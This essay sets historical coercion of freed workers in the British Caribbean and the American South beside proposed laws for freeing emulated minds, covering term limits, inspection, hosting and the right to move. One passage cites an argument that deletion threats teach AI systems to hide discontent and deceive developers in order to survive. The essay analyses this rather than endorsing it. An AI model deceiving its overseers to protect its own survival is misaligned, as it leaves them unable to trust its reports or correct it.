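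Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, the record of debates in Parliament, gives fuller totals for British Guiana in a March 1838 speech by the seconder of a motion to end apprenticeship. In the first eleven months, magistrates in the colony punished 8,152 people. They had 2,177 flogged, and the other 5,975 were imprisoned, lost free time or suffered some other penalty. Even if all fifteen of the colony's eventual magistrates had worked throughout, each would have punished about fifty people a month.

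Losing free time could be a heavy punishment, because apprentices used that time to grow food. In Barbados, Sturge and Harvey heard that an overseer who disliked a gang's work could bring the whole gang before a magistrate, who might take two, four or eight of their Saturdays.

Local authorities ran the prisons, not the magistrates, and in Jamaica that meant the planters. John Scoble, who traveled out with Sturge and Harvey, watched women on the treadmill in the jail at Bridgetown, Barbados. They were on their fifth ten-minute turn of the morning, and the driver was whipping them as hard as he had whipped the men. When two of them could no longer climb, other prisoners held their wrists to the rail, and the two women hung there while the steps struck their legs. The ban on sentencing women to a whipping had little effect if magistrates could send them to prisons where they would be whipped.

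### Making conditions worse within the letter of the law

Planters had given slaves many things that no statute required. In Jamaica these included salt fish, cooks and water carriers in the fields, watchmen to keep cattle off the workers' gardens, and lighter work for pregnant women. The Act obliged planters to supply only what the law had required for slaves, and many stopped supplying the rest. Others kept giving out fish but demanded extra work for it. According to Sturge and Harvey, workers on most sugar estates gave up their free half-day on Friday, which was supposed to feed them for the week, in return for five or six herrings.

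Jamaica's attorney general, Dowell O'Reilly, thought this was illegal. He argued that Parliament had passed the Act to improve the workers' position, so no one could read it as making them worse off. He also argued that if custom had been enough to make slavery lawful, it could also entitle apprentices to their fish. The planters got the opposite opinion from his predecessor, who was also a planter. The government did not enforce O'Reilly's view, and the planters' reading prevailed.

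The law limited weekly hours but did not set how they were divided among the days. Apprentices wanted nine-hour days, which completed the 40½ hours by the middle of Friday and left them time to walk to gardens that might be several miles away. Many planters insisted on eight-hour days, which kept the weekly total about the same but left free time in short periods at the end of each day, when workers were tired and it was nearly dark. Few apprentices had any way to measure an hour. When the governor, Sir Lionel Smith, investigated one gang's complaint of overwork, the workers offered as proof that they had stayed in the field until they "counted the stars". Sturge and Harvey estimated that planters commonly took 45 to 50 hours a week.

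The two end dates gave owners a reason to misclassify people, since a cook reclassified as a field worker owed two more years. Colthurst knew of one estate where the owner registered all 150 workers as field laborers. In 1834 the Jamaican assembly passed a law allowing reclassification. London disallowed it, but planters kept trying to reclassify workers.

The right to buy out the term failed for many workers because planters controlled the price. In Jamaica three people set it: the stipendiary magistrate, a local magistrate whom the owner chose, and another local magistrate whom those two agreed on. The local magistrates were nearly always planters. Witnesses swore to what the worker was worth per day. The tribunal multiplied this by the number of days left and usually took off a third for the risk of illness or death. If v is the sworn daily value and d the number of days left, the price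 was roughly

(2/3) × v × d

Honest and hard-working apprentices cost more. One magistrate, Woolfrye, was ashamed to hear owners swear that workers were excellent when they had recently sworn that the same workers were the worst on the estate.

The same planters valued labor much lower when they were paying for it. Sturge and Harvey found that two or three extra days of work at harvest often earned barely half the sworn value of one day, so an extra day brought in at most about v/4. A worker with no other income would therefore have needed (8/3) × d extra days to buy out d days of unpaid work, or about 2,667 extra days to buy out 1,000.

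Some apprentices did better in Kingston, where skilled workers could earn money in town. The magistrate R. R. Madden freed eighty there in about three months, at an average price of £25 in local currency, which was worth less than sterling. By contrast, a tribunal in a country parish set the price of George Davison's freedom at £300 sterling. The Anti-Slavery Society, which recorded the case, claimed that no one had asked so much for a slave in twenty years.

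The clause on children shows that workers could sometimes defeat the planters. If a child under twelve lacked support, a magistrate had to bind the child to the mother's employer until the age of twenty-one. Planters pressed mothers to agree, and some planters refused to let them nurse babies during working hours. Mothers sent their children to relatives or fed them from their own gardens. Griffith-Hughes found that mothers signed over only nine of the 39,013 Jamaican children freed in 1834.

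### James Williams and the official inquiry

Joseph Sturge, a wealthy English Quaker, went to the West Indies in late 1836 with Thomas Harvey and two others to find out how the Act was working. In Jamaica he met James Williams, an apprentice of about eighteen, paid for his freedom and brought him to England. Williams told his story to Archibald Palmer, a Scottish doctor who had sided with the apprentices as a stipendiary magistrate. The story came out as a pamphlet in June 1837.

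Documenting the American South's *James Williams, b. ca. 1819* summarizes the pamphlet. Williams said he had never been flogged as a slave, but had been flogged seven times and sent to the house of correction four times since the new law began. He thought masters were hurting apprentices as much as they could before losing them. He described magistrates who punished people for imagined insolence, prisoners cut by the treadmill, and drivers who called women out of their shackles before dawn for sex.

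Campaigners had paid for Williams's freedom, written down his words and published them, which gave readers good reason to be cautious. The Colonial Office therefore had the story checked. Over three weeks from September 1837, two commissioners heard evidence in Williams's home district from more than 120 apprentices, as well as magistrates and estate managers. In their report, which Sir George Strickland read to the Commons, they found "a few inconsiderable contradictions" but confirmed every important fact. They called the treadmill "an instrument rather of torture than of just and salutary punishment".

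The inquiry covered one district, so it could not show how typical Williams's treatment was. Sturge and Harvey's evidence is broader, but they were firm opponents of slavery and relied heavily on what apprentices and missionaries told them. Governor Smith, who had no reason to favor the abolitionists, admitted to the Jamaican assembly in October 1837 that apprentices were in some respects worse off than they had been as slaves. Williams went home that autumn and joined a case against his former owner for kidnapping and other abuses. A jury of white property owners found too little evidence to proceed.

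### What defenders could say for it

No general revolt followed the start of apprenticeship, although many planters had predicted disaster. On 1 August 1834 people in Jamaica went to church and celebrated, and the governor had to call out troops on only one estate, where workers were striking for full freedom. Antigua's immediate emancipation was also peaceful, so the calm is weak evidence that the delay was necessary.

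Defenders also pointed to the sugar crop. In May 1835 planters in the Jamaican parish of Trelawny warned that they might have to stop growing export crops, yet a newspaper comparison of twenty estates there found that the 1835 crop was 9.7 percent larger than the 1834 crop. Lord Sligo, the governor, had found in an early survey that apprentices would do extra paid work on 68 percent of estates and refused on only 8 percent.

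Sugar output in Jamaica as a whole fell during apprenticeship, contrary to the claim that it held up. Griffith-Hughes gives average production of 68,465 tons a year in 1824–1833 and 54,225 tons in 1834–1838, a fall of 21 percent. She puts much of the blame on planters who expected a labor shortage, planted less cane and cut some of it too early. Output fell another 38 percent in the years after apprenticeship ended, so a defender of apprenticeship could still argue that compulsion had slowed the decline.

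Some magistrates did protect workers, which is the best point in the system's favor. Cazzola notes that they fined employers for assault, illegal whipping and withheld allowances. They could also free an apprentice in the worst cases. Apprentices knew the law well enough to use it. Williams once told his master that the law did not allow a beating and that he would complain to the magistrate.

In the Commons, William Gladstone relied on the magistrates' own reports. Of 55 magistrates who had written from Jamaica in mid-1837, he counted only nine as critical of apprenticeship. Justus, who attacked apprenticeship in the 1838 pamphlet *The Evidence of the Real Merits of the Negro Apprenticeship*, counted fifteen in the same reports and pointed to damaging admissions in many of the others. Justus was as partisan as Gladstone, but made a good case that a district might be quiet because its workers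 were afraid. In June 1836 a magistrate in Trelawny had reported "uninterrupted tranquillity". A year later Lyon, another magistrate in the parish, explained that complaints there were rare because managers were locking people in estate cells for up to twenty-four hours at a time, and workers who knew that magistrates allowed this saw no point in complaining. Another magistrate, Dillon, who had written the most glowing report, later lost his post for cruelty to apprentices.

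### Why it ended two years early

Strickland's motion of 29 March 1838 would have ended apprenticeship for everyone that August. West India planters and merchants petitioned against it, calling the remaining two years part of a national bargain. They also wanted new laws on vagrancy and on masters and servants in place before full freedom. The government also opposed the motion, and the Commons rejected it by 269 votes to 215.

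Ministers offered stricter regulation instead. In April, Parliament passed an amending Act and acknowledged in its preamble that apprentices needed further protection (the text is in pdavis.nl's *Legislation on the slave trade*). The Act let governors regulate working hours by proclamation, which deprived planters of a favorite tactic, setting those hours themselves.

The colonial assemblies then ended the system themselves. House servants and other non-field workers were already due for release on 1 August 1838, and Strickland had asked how field workers could be expected to watch them go and then serve two more years contentedly. Cazzola thinks fear of a general rebellion helped to persuade the assemblies. Griffith-Hughes adds that Jamaica's assembly wanted to be rid of what it saw as Colonial Office meddling. Planters may also have seen little value in two more years of labor under closer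 inspection. Barbados released its field workers on 1 August 1838 and barred estates from evicting them for three months except for misconduct, under a law summarized in UNB Libraries' *An Act for terminating the Apprenticeship of the Praedial Labourers*.

### Whose time counts toward the end date

The simplest lesson to infer from the British case is that a law freeing emulations should set the same end date for all of them. If emulated accountants went free after four years and emulated engineers after six, owners would classify many accountants as engineers to keep them for two more years.

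Choosing between calendar time and the emulation's own time is harder. The table applies the British rules to an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed.

| British rule | If the law counts calendar time, the emulation experiences | If the law counts the emulation's time, the calendar shows |
|---|---|---|
| Six-year term | 6,000 years | About 2.2 days |
| 45 hours of work a week | 45,000 hours of work in every 19 years | 2.7 minutes of work in every 10 |
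| Visit every two weeks | A visit every 38 years | A visit every 20 minutes |
| Answer to a complaint within a day | A wait of 2.7 years | A wait of about 86 seconds |

A transition period for emulations needs limits on both calendar time and experienced time, because the host controls how fast the emulation runs. With only a calendar limit, the host could speed the emulation up and get several lifetimes of unpaid work before the deadline. With only a limit on experienced time, the host could pause the emulation or run it very slowly, delaying its freedom for centuries. The term should therefore end when the emulation reaches either limit, and the limit on experienced time should be short.

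A former owner could also get around an end date by starting a new worker from an old backup whenever the last worker's term ran out. The 1833 Act freed children from birth, and a transition law could likewise free every copy started after it took effect. But the clause on unsupported children would be far more dangerous for copies. Jamaican mothers kept their children out of the planters' control by feeding them, whereas a new copy would start with no money and an immediate need for hardware. A law that let a host demand work from any copy that could not pay for its own running would return almost every new copy to the former owner's control.

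Lawmakers could avoid a dispute like the one over salt fish by forbidding hosts to make any emulation worse off than it was in the year before the law passed. The rule would have to cover speed, contact with friends, time to rest and anything else the owner had provided voluntarily. If it covered only hardware and power, the host could take the rest away or return it only in exchange for overtime.

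The buy-out price also needs a check that Jamaica lacked. The law could let the former owner state what the emulation's work was worth, then make the owner pay at least that rate for any overtime. An owner who exaggerated would have to pay more for overtime. The emulation would also need the right to sell its spare hours to other employers. Otherwise, the former owner could state a high rate and offer no overtime.

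### Inspecting workers who live a thousand times faster

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience about 19 years between a human inspector's weekly visits. Its host could mistreat it for a decade of that time, then treat it well for long enough to hide the signs. Even Jamaica's most conscientious magistrates could not have policed an estate by visiting it once every 19 years.

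Automatic logs would help with anything a machine can count. Tamper-resistant hardware could record each time a host started, paused, copied, restored or deleted an emulation, and how fast it ran. Such records would have given the gang that counted stars exact figures for its hours. The hardware could also record whether the host had passed on the emulation's complaints, and automatically stop the work when the term ended.

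They would be much less useful for judging how the emulation felt about its work. A record of sixty hours in one week would not show whether the last fifteen were voluntary or the host had threatened to cut off the emulation's friends. A log with no complaints would be as ambiguous as Trelawny's report of tranquillity. The logs would also miss any copy running on unregistered hardware.

A host could also get rid of a witness by restoring an emulation from a file saved before the abuse. The restored worker would honestly say that nothing had happened. A log would show the restoration but not the reason for it, so the law would have to require hosts to keep the discarded version until an inspector had reviewed the case.

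One remedy would be to give an emulation that complained the right to be paused until an inspector arrived. It would experience no wait, even if the inspector took a week. The host would lose that week's work, which would give it a reason to settle genuine complaints quickly, but also to punish anyone who complained. Someone other than the host would therefore need the power to restart the emulation, and a copy of its file in case the host refused.

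Emulations could also work as inspectors, running as fast as the workers. They could visit every ten minutes of calendar time, which would be once a week for the worker. But if all the inspectors were copies of one person, a host who learned to deceive or win over that person could do the same with every inspector in the country. The abuses by Lloyd and Brownson stood out partly because different people replaced them and punished far less. An inspectorate would need copies of many different people, and would have to move them between hosts.

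The most convenient place to run fast inspectors would be on the host's own servers, next to the workers. The host could then slow them down, read their notes or cut them off, which would make them even more dependent than magistrates who slept in planters' houses. To prevent this, the government would have to own the machines the inspectors ran on and pay for the connection to the host's servers. If it could not afford enough inspectors to keep up, it could limit how fast hosts ran emulations during the transition. If emulations ran at human speed, a worker visited weekly would experience only a week between visits.

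## Whether the freed can live without their former owners

Antigua skipped apprenticeship, so from August 1834 people there could legally refuse any job. But planters owned and farmed almost all the land, and nearly everyone still had to work on an estate to eat. The planters had little reason to expect higher labor costs, which may help explain why they were willing to skip apprenticeship.

When apprenticeship ended in Barbados in 1838, plantations owned more than 95 percent of the island's land, according to VoxEU's *Labour coercion and outside options*. Freed families lived in estate cottages and grew food on small plots that also belonged to the planter. If they refused to work, the planter could evict them, and constables could arrest them for squatting if they stayed. Colonial laws kept them from moving to other islands.

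The neighboring island of St. Vincent also grew only sugar in 1838, but on a ring of low land around the coast. The hills inside the ring were fertile but unsuited to sugar, and the government owned 70 percent of the island as Crown land. The available land made little difference under slavery, because the island was too small for runaways to hide on. After 1838 freed people moved into the hills and farmed there, with or without permission.

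### How planters closed off the land

In many colonies, at least half of the freed people had left the estates by the autumn of 1838. Many came back by spring because they could not find other work, but wages had risen sharply and stayed high until 1845. By 1848 wages had fallen to their pre-emancipation level. Dippel, Greif and Trefler (2015), in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, attribute this fall to planters' growing skill in using legislatures, courts and police to make life off the estates harder.

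Freed people had expected to keep the cottages and gardens they had used as slaves, but planters began by treating these homes and gardens as security for good behavior. During the sugar harvest, workers had to put in about 90 hours a week, just when their own crops were ready. A planter could evict anyone who refused and destroy their crops. Colonial laws soon made this legal by treating the workers as tenants at will, whom a landlord can remove at any time.

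People who wanted their own land had trouble buying it. The Crown owned 83 percent of Trinidad but kept this land off the market until indentured workers were arriving from India in large numbers. Other colonies set artificially high prices or sold only large lots. Some laws stopped laborers from pooling their money to buy an estate and divide it, and planters pressed one another not to sell.

Those who did get land could lose it through taxes. *The Rents From Trade and Coercive Institutions* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler 2016), an earlier draft of the same study, points out that a smallholder with five acres might pay more than a planter with 500. After 1869 the Jamaican government took back 18,000 acres from smallholders who had not paid. Planters also opposed import duties on food, because cheap imported flour and rice reduced what a small farmer could earn. In 1853 the Virgin Islands government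 doubled its tax on livestock, the main peasant product, and set off a major riot.

People who could not buy land often squatted on Crown land or abandoned estates. Every colony passed laws against trespass and vagrancy and kept strengthening them. Many local magistrates were former overseers, and some treated trespass as theft, so a person could go to jail for entering an estate that nobody was using. Even Edward Eyre, the governor of Jamaica, complained about this. In 1865 a crowd gathered at the courthouse in Morant Bay, Jamaica, where a villager was on trial for grazing animals on an abandoned estate. Violence spread across the island, and about 600 people died.

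These laws did not keep Jamaicans on the estates. The island had about 10,000 squatters in 1844 and perhaps 40,000 by the mid-1860s. The number of small farms that people owned outright rose from 2,114 in 1838 to 50,000 in 1860 and 111,957 in 1890. As estates failed, planters had less money to guard a growing amount of idle land. By 1890 small farmers and squatters produced 39 percent of Jamaica's exports, up from about 10 percent in 1850.

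In Guyana, by contrast, sugar remained dominant until at least 1913, although the colony had a large hinterland. Its planters brought in far more indentured workers than those of any other colony in the study. Unused land somewhere in the colony was therefore not enough to free workers from the estates.

### How the alternative sets the wage

Keeping people off land that planters were not using could still make the planters money. Dippel and colleagues show this with a model in which plots of land run from best to worst. Planters grow sugar on the best plots, and the law keeps workers off the next best, which lie idle, so independent farmers have to use poorer land. A worker who quits an estate gets the worst plot in use, and the more land the law closes, the worse that plot is.

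The planter and the worker then bargain over the wage:

wage = (1 − b) × output + b × outside option

Output is the value of what the worker produces on the estate, and b is the employer's bargaining strength, from 0 to 1. If output is 100, b is 0.5 and the worker could earn 60 on a farm, the wage is 80. If a squatting law cuts that outside option to 20, the wage falls to 60, even though the worker produces as much as before. The same law lowers the wage more when the employer is stronger. If b is 0.9, the wage falls from 64 to 28.

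The planter never has to threaten this worker directly. VoxEU quotes the economist Arthur Lewis, who noticed the same thing in 1954 and wrote that influential plantation owners were often "engaged in turning the peasants off their lands".

In the model, planters also pay for coercion through a tax. They get as much coercion as their political influence allows, and that influence depends on how many planters there are. Below a certain number of planters, coercion stops.

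### Fourteen colonies from 1838 to 1913

Dippel and colleagues used the long fall in sugar prices to test the model. By 1913 sugar sold for a quarter of its 1838 price. Estates should have needed fewer workers and paid them less, yet across fourteen colonies there was no correlation between sugar prices and wages. They propose that cheap sugar reduced the demand for labor but also weakened the planters, who then had less power to keep people off the land.

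They took the daily wages of field workers, the number of people jailed and the value of exports from the Colonial Blue Books, the volumes of statistics that each colony sent to London every year. They have wages for 93 percent of the combinations of colony and year, and incarceration rates for 84 percent. They measure planter power by sugar's share of a colony's exports. Sugar needed an expensive mill close to the fields, so it remained a planters' crop, whereas small farmers could raise livestock or grow arrowroot and cocoa.

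Barbados and the Virgin Islands show the pattern most clearly. Barbados was so well suited to sugar that sugar still made up 85 percent of its exports thirty years after emancipation. Hurricanes hit the Virgin Islands in 1848 and 1852, and sugar prices were so low that planters could not afford to rebuild. Many abandoned their land, and former slaves raised livestock on it. Over about twenty years, the ratio of wages in the Virgin Islands to wages in Barbados rose to 2.7 times its earlier level. The incarceration rate in the Virgin Islands fell by 1.5 percentage points relative to Barbados, from a base of about 2 percent of the population a year.

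For all fourteen colonies, they estimated the effects of sugar prices and planter power separately. The table shows what their estimates imply for the whole period, with logarithms converted to percentages. Jamaica falls between the last two groups.

| Colonies | Wage effect of cheaper sugar | Wage effect of weaker planters | Net wage effect | Effect on incarceration, as a share of the average rate |
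|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed in sugar (Antigua, Barbados, Guyana, Nevis, St. Kitts) | −21% | 0 | −21% | 0 |
| Partly left sugar (St. Lucia, Tobago, Trinidad) | −21% | +27% | 0 | −29% |
| Left sugar entirely (Dominica, Grenada, Montserrat, St. Vincent, Virgin Islands) | −21% | +55% | +22% | −54% |

Rising wages might have caused sugar's share of exports to fall, rather than the reverse. If people found better work elsewhere, for instance, planters would have had to pay more and some would have gone out of business. Dippel and colleagues therefore looked for what statisticians call instruments, in this case causes of sugar's decline that had nothing to do with the labor market.

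One instrument combines the price of sugar with the share of a colony's land that was highly suitable for growing it. A specialist rated more than 640,000 small squares of land by temperature, rainfall, elevation, slope, soil acidity and soil texture. When the price fell, planters gave up poorer land first, so sugar declined faster in colonies with less of the best land. The other instrument is hurricane damage, measured by how far sugar exports fell in the two years around each of 28 storms. The estimated effect on wages hardly changed when it was based only on the part of sugar's decline that these two instruments predict, with a coefficient of −0.45 compared with −0.44 before.

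The instruments are worse at separating the effect of law from the effect of land. A hurricane that ruined an estate left fields for squatters even if the legislature changed nothing. Steep ground that was bad for sugar might also have been good for other crops. The study is therefore strong evidence that wages rose where plantations collapsed, but weaker evidence that milder laws were the reason. This distinction matters to anyone drafting a law, because repealing a law against squatting helps only if there is land available to squat on.

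Some results do count against an explanation based on labor demand alone. No other major export crop had a statistically significant negative effect on wages when it replaced sugar in the analysis. In a comparison of parishes within Grenada, Jamaica and Nevis, about six more people per thousand died each year where sugar's share of a parish's farmland rose by ten percentage points, even after allowing for anything that affected the whole colony in that year.

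The figures so far come from the 2017 revision of the working paper. The abstract of the journal version, Dippel, Greif and Trefler's *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (2020), reports the same main findings: where planters lost power, incarceration fell, wages rose and fewer people worked in formal agriculture. The 2017 abstract also attributed most of the wage increase to reduced coercion, but the published abstract omits this.

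The direction of the effect is much better established than its size, on which summaries of the research disagree. VoxEU reports that halving the planters' power raised wages by 60 percent, and that coercion accounts for about three-quarters of that effect. The 2017 estimate implies a rise of only about 25 percent if sugar fell from all of a colony's exports to half. UCLA Anderson Review's *An Early Episode of How Corporate Profits Shaped Labor Markets*, which describes a 2018 version, says wages rose 38 percent more in Grenada than in Barbados.

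### What incarceration rates miss

In the 2017 version, incarceration was the only form of coercion that Dippel and colleagues could track across colonies, and they acknowledge that it is a poor measure. Of the methods they describe, laws against squatting were the most likely to put people in jail, while evicting a family, refusing to sell it land or stopping it from emigrating might never do so. The Blue Books also do not record why people were jailed, so the figures include ordinary thieves.

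Evidence on the reasons comes mostly from Grenada, where two-thirds of court cases between 1850 and 1890 involved coercion of this kind. UCLA Anderson Review reports this as two-thirds of all incarcerations on the islands, which the working paper does not support.

A low rate could mean that coercion was working. A Barbadian who went back to the cane fields because the planter threatened to take the cottage would not appear in any prison record. The 2016 draft partly accounts for such coercion with an index of taxes that favored planters over smallholders. Between 1838 and 1913, the share of exports grown on plantations fell by 40 percentage points in the average colony. Dippel and colleagues estimate that this decline lowered the tax index by about one standard deviation.

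### Hardware in place of land

Emulations would need hardware far more urgently than freed people needed land. A family evicted in Barbados could carry some food and walk to the next estate. An emulation that lost its server would stop at once, and would be dead if nobody had kept its file. Even if someone had, the emulation could not look for another host, complain to an inspector or go to court while it was paused.

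The emulation's outside option could therefore be close to nothing. Its employer might also be in a stronger position than a planter was. The wage formula assumes that a planter who fails to reach a deal earns nothing, but a firm that lost one emulated accountant could probably start another. Suppose that output is 100, the emulation's outside option is 20 and the firm could make 30 without it. That leaves 50 to bargain over, and if they split it equally, the emulation gets 20 plus 25, or 45. If the firm could make nothing without it, the emulation would get 60.

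The threat of deletion might also make an emulation hide its discontent. Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that making AI systems comply under such a threat teaches them to deceive their developers. She adds that the threat works only if the system values its own survival and the developer has a lasting advantage over it. An emulation of a person would probably want to survive, and a host that controlled its hardware and read its messages would have a very large advantage.

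Emulations could be better off than Barbadians in one way, because manufacturers can build more computers, whereas nobody could make more land. If many independent firms sold hosting, a freed emulation might easily find a new host. Employers would then have the same motive as the planters to close off alternatives by law. They could lobby for a minimum purchase that no single emulation could afford, license fees that are the same for small and large hosts, or a ban on cooperatives in which emulations pool their savings to buy servers.

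A ban on running emulations on unregistered hardware would be harder to argue against, because inspectors would need it to find secret copies. But if the law also punished the emulation, it would work much like a squatting law, because an emulation that escaped from an abusive host to an unregistered machine would be a criminal. The law should punish only the operator, charge small hosts no more per server than large ones, and require any emulation found on an illegal machine to be moved to a legal one.

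### Giving an emulation somewhere to go

Little has been written on how a freed emulation could leave its host. The West Indian record suggests possible remedies: a right to move, publicly provided hosting, notice before shutdown, and ownership of hardware.

A right to move would require the host to hand over the emulation's data when it wanted to leave. The law would have to cover these points:

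- The host must supply the emulation's latest state, not an old backup, in a form that other hosts can run.
- The emulation must be able to keep running, and to talk to other hosts, until the transfer.
- An independent party should hold a copy of the file from the start, so that the host cannot prevent a move by refusing to release it.
- Once the new host has confirmed that the emulation is running, the old host must delete its own copies. Otherwise it could start the same worker again.

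Inspectors could confirm the first three fairly easily, but it would be very hard to prove that a firm had kept no hidden backup.

The right to move would also do little to help emulations if every host offered the same terms. Workers in Barbados could leave one estate for another, but the next planter also owned the cottages they would live in. A regulator would need to check how many hosts were independent, since several firms might rent space in the same data center.

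Public hosting would raise wages even for emulations that never used it. In the earlier example, with output at 100 and b at 0.5, a public server that raised the outside option from 20 to 40 would raise the wage from 60 to 70. In Trinidad, the Crown had plenty of land but held it back while planters needed workers, and a government with discretion over hosting could withhold it in the same way. The law would therefore have to give each emulation an enforceable right to hosting that did not depend on taking whatever job an official offered.

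Copying could make such a right extremely expensive. A firm might run a million copies for a busy month and then leave the public to support them. Whoever ordered a copy should have to pay into a hosting fund before starting it. If an emulation copied itself, the copies could share its existing entitlement, though this would leave each of them poorer.

Notice before shutdown is the cheapest of the four and would stop an employer from using sudden eviction as a threat. Barbados did something similar in 1838, when it barred estates from evicting most freed field workers for three months. For emulations, the law would need to set a minimum notice period in both calendar time and experienced time, for the same reason that a transition period needs limits on both. The host would also have to keep running an emulation that stopped working for the firm. But an emulation with nowhere to go when the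 notice period ended would be no better off.

Owning the hardware it runs on would give an emulation the most independence. Such hardware is the closest equivalent to the small farms that Jamaicans bought, and a later government would find it harder to take away than a place on a public server. But a computer needs power, repairs, a building and a network connection. An emulation that owned a server in its former owner's data center would still depend on that owner. It could also lose the server over an unpaid bill, as Jamaican smallholders lost land over unpaid taxes.

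Few emulations could afford hardware if wages were close to running costs. A legislature could require former owners to give each emulation enough hardware to run at human speed, or the money to rent it. If running an emulation cost $10 a year, $200 invested at a steady 5 percent would pay for it indefinitely. When Britain abolished slavery, it paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, and the freed people got no land.

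Guaranteed hosting is the most important of these remedies, because the right to move and the notice period both depend on having somewhere to go. The guarantee would also fail without the right to move, since a host could keep an emulation's file. A law should include both the guarantee and the right to move from the first day, with a notice period long enough to cover a move. Grants of hardware could follow, and would protect emulations if a later government cut public hosting.

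### Whether a poor emulation could live slowly

In hard times in the past, some people sold themselves or their children into slavery to avoid starving. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that a poor emulation could instead run more slowly and remain free, so fewer emulations would end up enslaved.

If cost is proportional to speed, as Hanson expects, an emulation that costs $10 a year at human speed would cost ten cents a year at one hundredth of that speed. With $10 in savings, it could last a century without working. People on poor hillside farms in Jamaica similarly had a meager living that still let them turn down bad wages.

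But a slow emulation would not get more life for its money. At one hundredth of human speed, a century would feel like one year. Slowing down lets an emulation wait for wages to rise, hardware to get cheaper or a court to decide its case. It does not help much if the emulation needs to earn a living, because it would also work a hundred times more slowly. Some costs, such as data storage, might not fall with speed at all.

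A slow emulation would also be easier to exploit. If an employer left an offer open for a week, the emulation would have less than two hours of its own time to think about it. Thirty days' notice of a shutdown would feel like about seven hours. Most importantly, the emulation would still be running on someone else's computer. Hanson's answer covers an emulation that cannot afford much hardware, but not one whose host refuses to let it go or shuts it down.

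Running emulations slowly could still make public hosting affordable. Hosting a billion emulations at human speed would cost $10 billion a year, at $10 each, but only $100 million at one hundredth of that speed. An emulation that had just left its employer would need to think at a normal pace while it looked for work, so the law could guarantee human speed for the first month, for about 80 cents each, and a slower speed after that.

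## Protecting the right to quit and be hired elsewhere: the Black Codes and their successors

Guaranteed hosting would give a freed emulation somewhere to go, but the law could still punish it for leaving, or punish anyone who hired it. Southern legislatures did both to freed people after 1865. Congress and the army ended most of the openly racial laws within about two years. The states then relied on laws that did not mention race, some of which lasted well into the twentieth century.

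### What the codes of 1865 required

Mississippi passed its code in November 1865, and South Carolina followed in December. The Mississippi text, in Teaching American History's *Black Codes of Mississippi*, begins by giving Black people new rights to sue, marry one another and own personal property. The same act barred them from renting land outside incorporated towns, so a family that wanted to farm would usually have to work for a landowner.

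From January 1866 every Black resident needed a lawful home or job and written proof of it. For most people the proof would be a labor contract. Someone who lived by odd jobs needed a license from the mayor or a county official, who could revoke it. A worker who quit "without good cause" before the contract ended lost all pay for that year, so someone on a yearly contract who left in November could lose ten months' wages.

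Officers had to arrest workers who quit, and any private citizen could do so. Digital History's *Mississippi Black Code* sets the reward for an arrest at $5 plus ten cents a mile, which the employer paid and then took out of the worker's wages. A worker caught fifty miles away therefore lost $10 in wages. Anyone who persuaded a worker to leave, knowingly hired one who had left, or gave such a person food or clothing faced a fine of $25 to $200 and had to compensate the employer.

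The law treated Black adults without lawful employment as vagrants, who risked a fine of up to $50 and ten days in jail. Sheriffs hired out anyone who could not pay the fine for other minor offenses, including "insulting gestures".

The code also let courts take children from poor families. Officials had to report Black children who were orphans or whose parents could not support them, and a court then bound these children to a master until they grew up. The legislature had helped to create the parents' poverty by keeping them from renting farms. Former owners had first claim to the children. A master could whip an apprentice moderately and recapture one who ran away. South Carolina had similar rules, under which the master owed an apprentice at most $60 when the term ended, according to a newspaper printing of the state's code held by the University of South Carolina Libraries.

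South Carolina called Black workers under contract "servants" and their employers "masters". According to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *South Carolina's 'Black Code'*, farm servants had to work from sunrise to sunset and needed permission to leave the premises or have visitors. Those who quit without good cause lost the wages they were owed. A judge could also have a servant whipped or fined for breaking the contract, then order the servant back to work.

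South Carolina's code required Black people to get a yearly license from a judge for any trade except farming or contract service. The judge had to be satisfied of the applicant's skill and character, and the license cost shopkeepers and peddlers $100 and artisans $10. Farmhands who knew carpentry and quit to set up shop would forfeit their wages, might then be unable to pay for the license, and would be vagrants if they found no other work. The code also threatened Charleston's freeborn Black artisans, who had run their own businesses before the war. The National Constitution Center's *Black Codes* includes a clause that gave Black people who moved to the state twenty days to find two property owners to guarantee a bond.

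### How federal authorities set the codes aside

General Daniel Sickles, the military governor of South Carolina, overrode the state's Black Code on 17 January 1866. According to *The South Carolina Black Code and Its Legacy* (McIntyre 2016), his order required all laws to apply equally to all inhabitants, opened every trade to everyone, and allowed officials to use only those vagrancy laws that also covered whites.

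A week later General Alfred Terry blocked a vagrancy act in Virginia that did not mention race. The act covered people without means who refused to work for "the usual and common wages". Terry, in *General Order Number Four*, pointed out that employers in many counties had met and agreed to hold wages down. Their agreed wage had become the usual one, so the act would make refusing it a crime. He expected employers elsewhere to make similar agreements once they had a law to enforce them.

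Federal officials did not always take the workers' side. In Mississippi, the Freedmen's Bureau, which Congress had set up to help freed people, put the state's labor law in force on 31 December 1865, according to a Bureau record on FromThePage. In South Carolina, the Bureau's new head, General Robert Scott, threatened to arrest freedmen who left plantations in breach of contract and make them work on the roads. He also helped workers negotiate better terms. Like many Northerners, he thought that contracts should be fair and that workers should have to complete them.

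In April 1866 Congress passed the Civil Rights Act over President Andrew Johnson's veto. It gave Black citizens the same rights as whites to make contracts, sue, and rent or buy property, and it overrode conflicting state laws. South Carolina repealed most of its code that September but kept its vagrancy law. Congress proposed the Fourteenth Amendment the same year and put most of the former Confederacy under military rule in 1867.

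A rule of equal treatment does not stop a state from treating all workers harshly. In July 1865, before either code existed, General Quincy Gillmore warned that slight changes to New England's apprenticeship and vagrancy laws would be enough to keep freed people in "practical slavery".

### Laws that did not mention race

Virginia's legislators had copied their definition of a vagrant almost word for word from an 1836 Pennsylvania law, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Vagrancy Act of 1866*. A Richmond newspaper could therefore answer Terry that the act applied to everyone, and that white vagrants had been hired out under the old law. But hundreds of thousands of newly freed people were looking for work or lost relatives, and almost no white Virginians were in that position. The act remained law until 1904, but nobody knows how often officials enforced it.

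Vagrancy laws pressured workers, while enticement laws pressured the employers who might hire them. Enticement became an offense in English law during the labor shortage after the Black Death, but by the 1850s American states treated it as a minor civil wrong. After the Civil War, every Southern state except Tennessee made it a crime again (Naidu 2010, *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets*).

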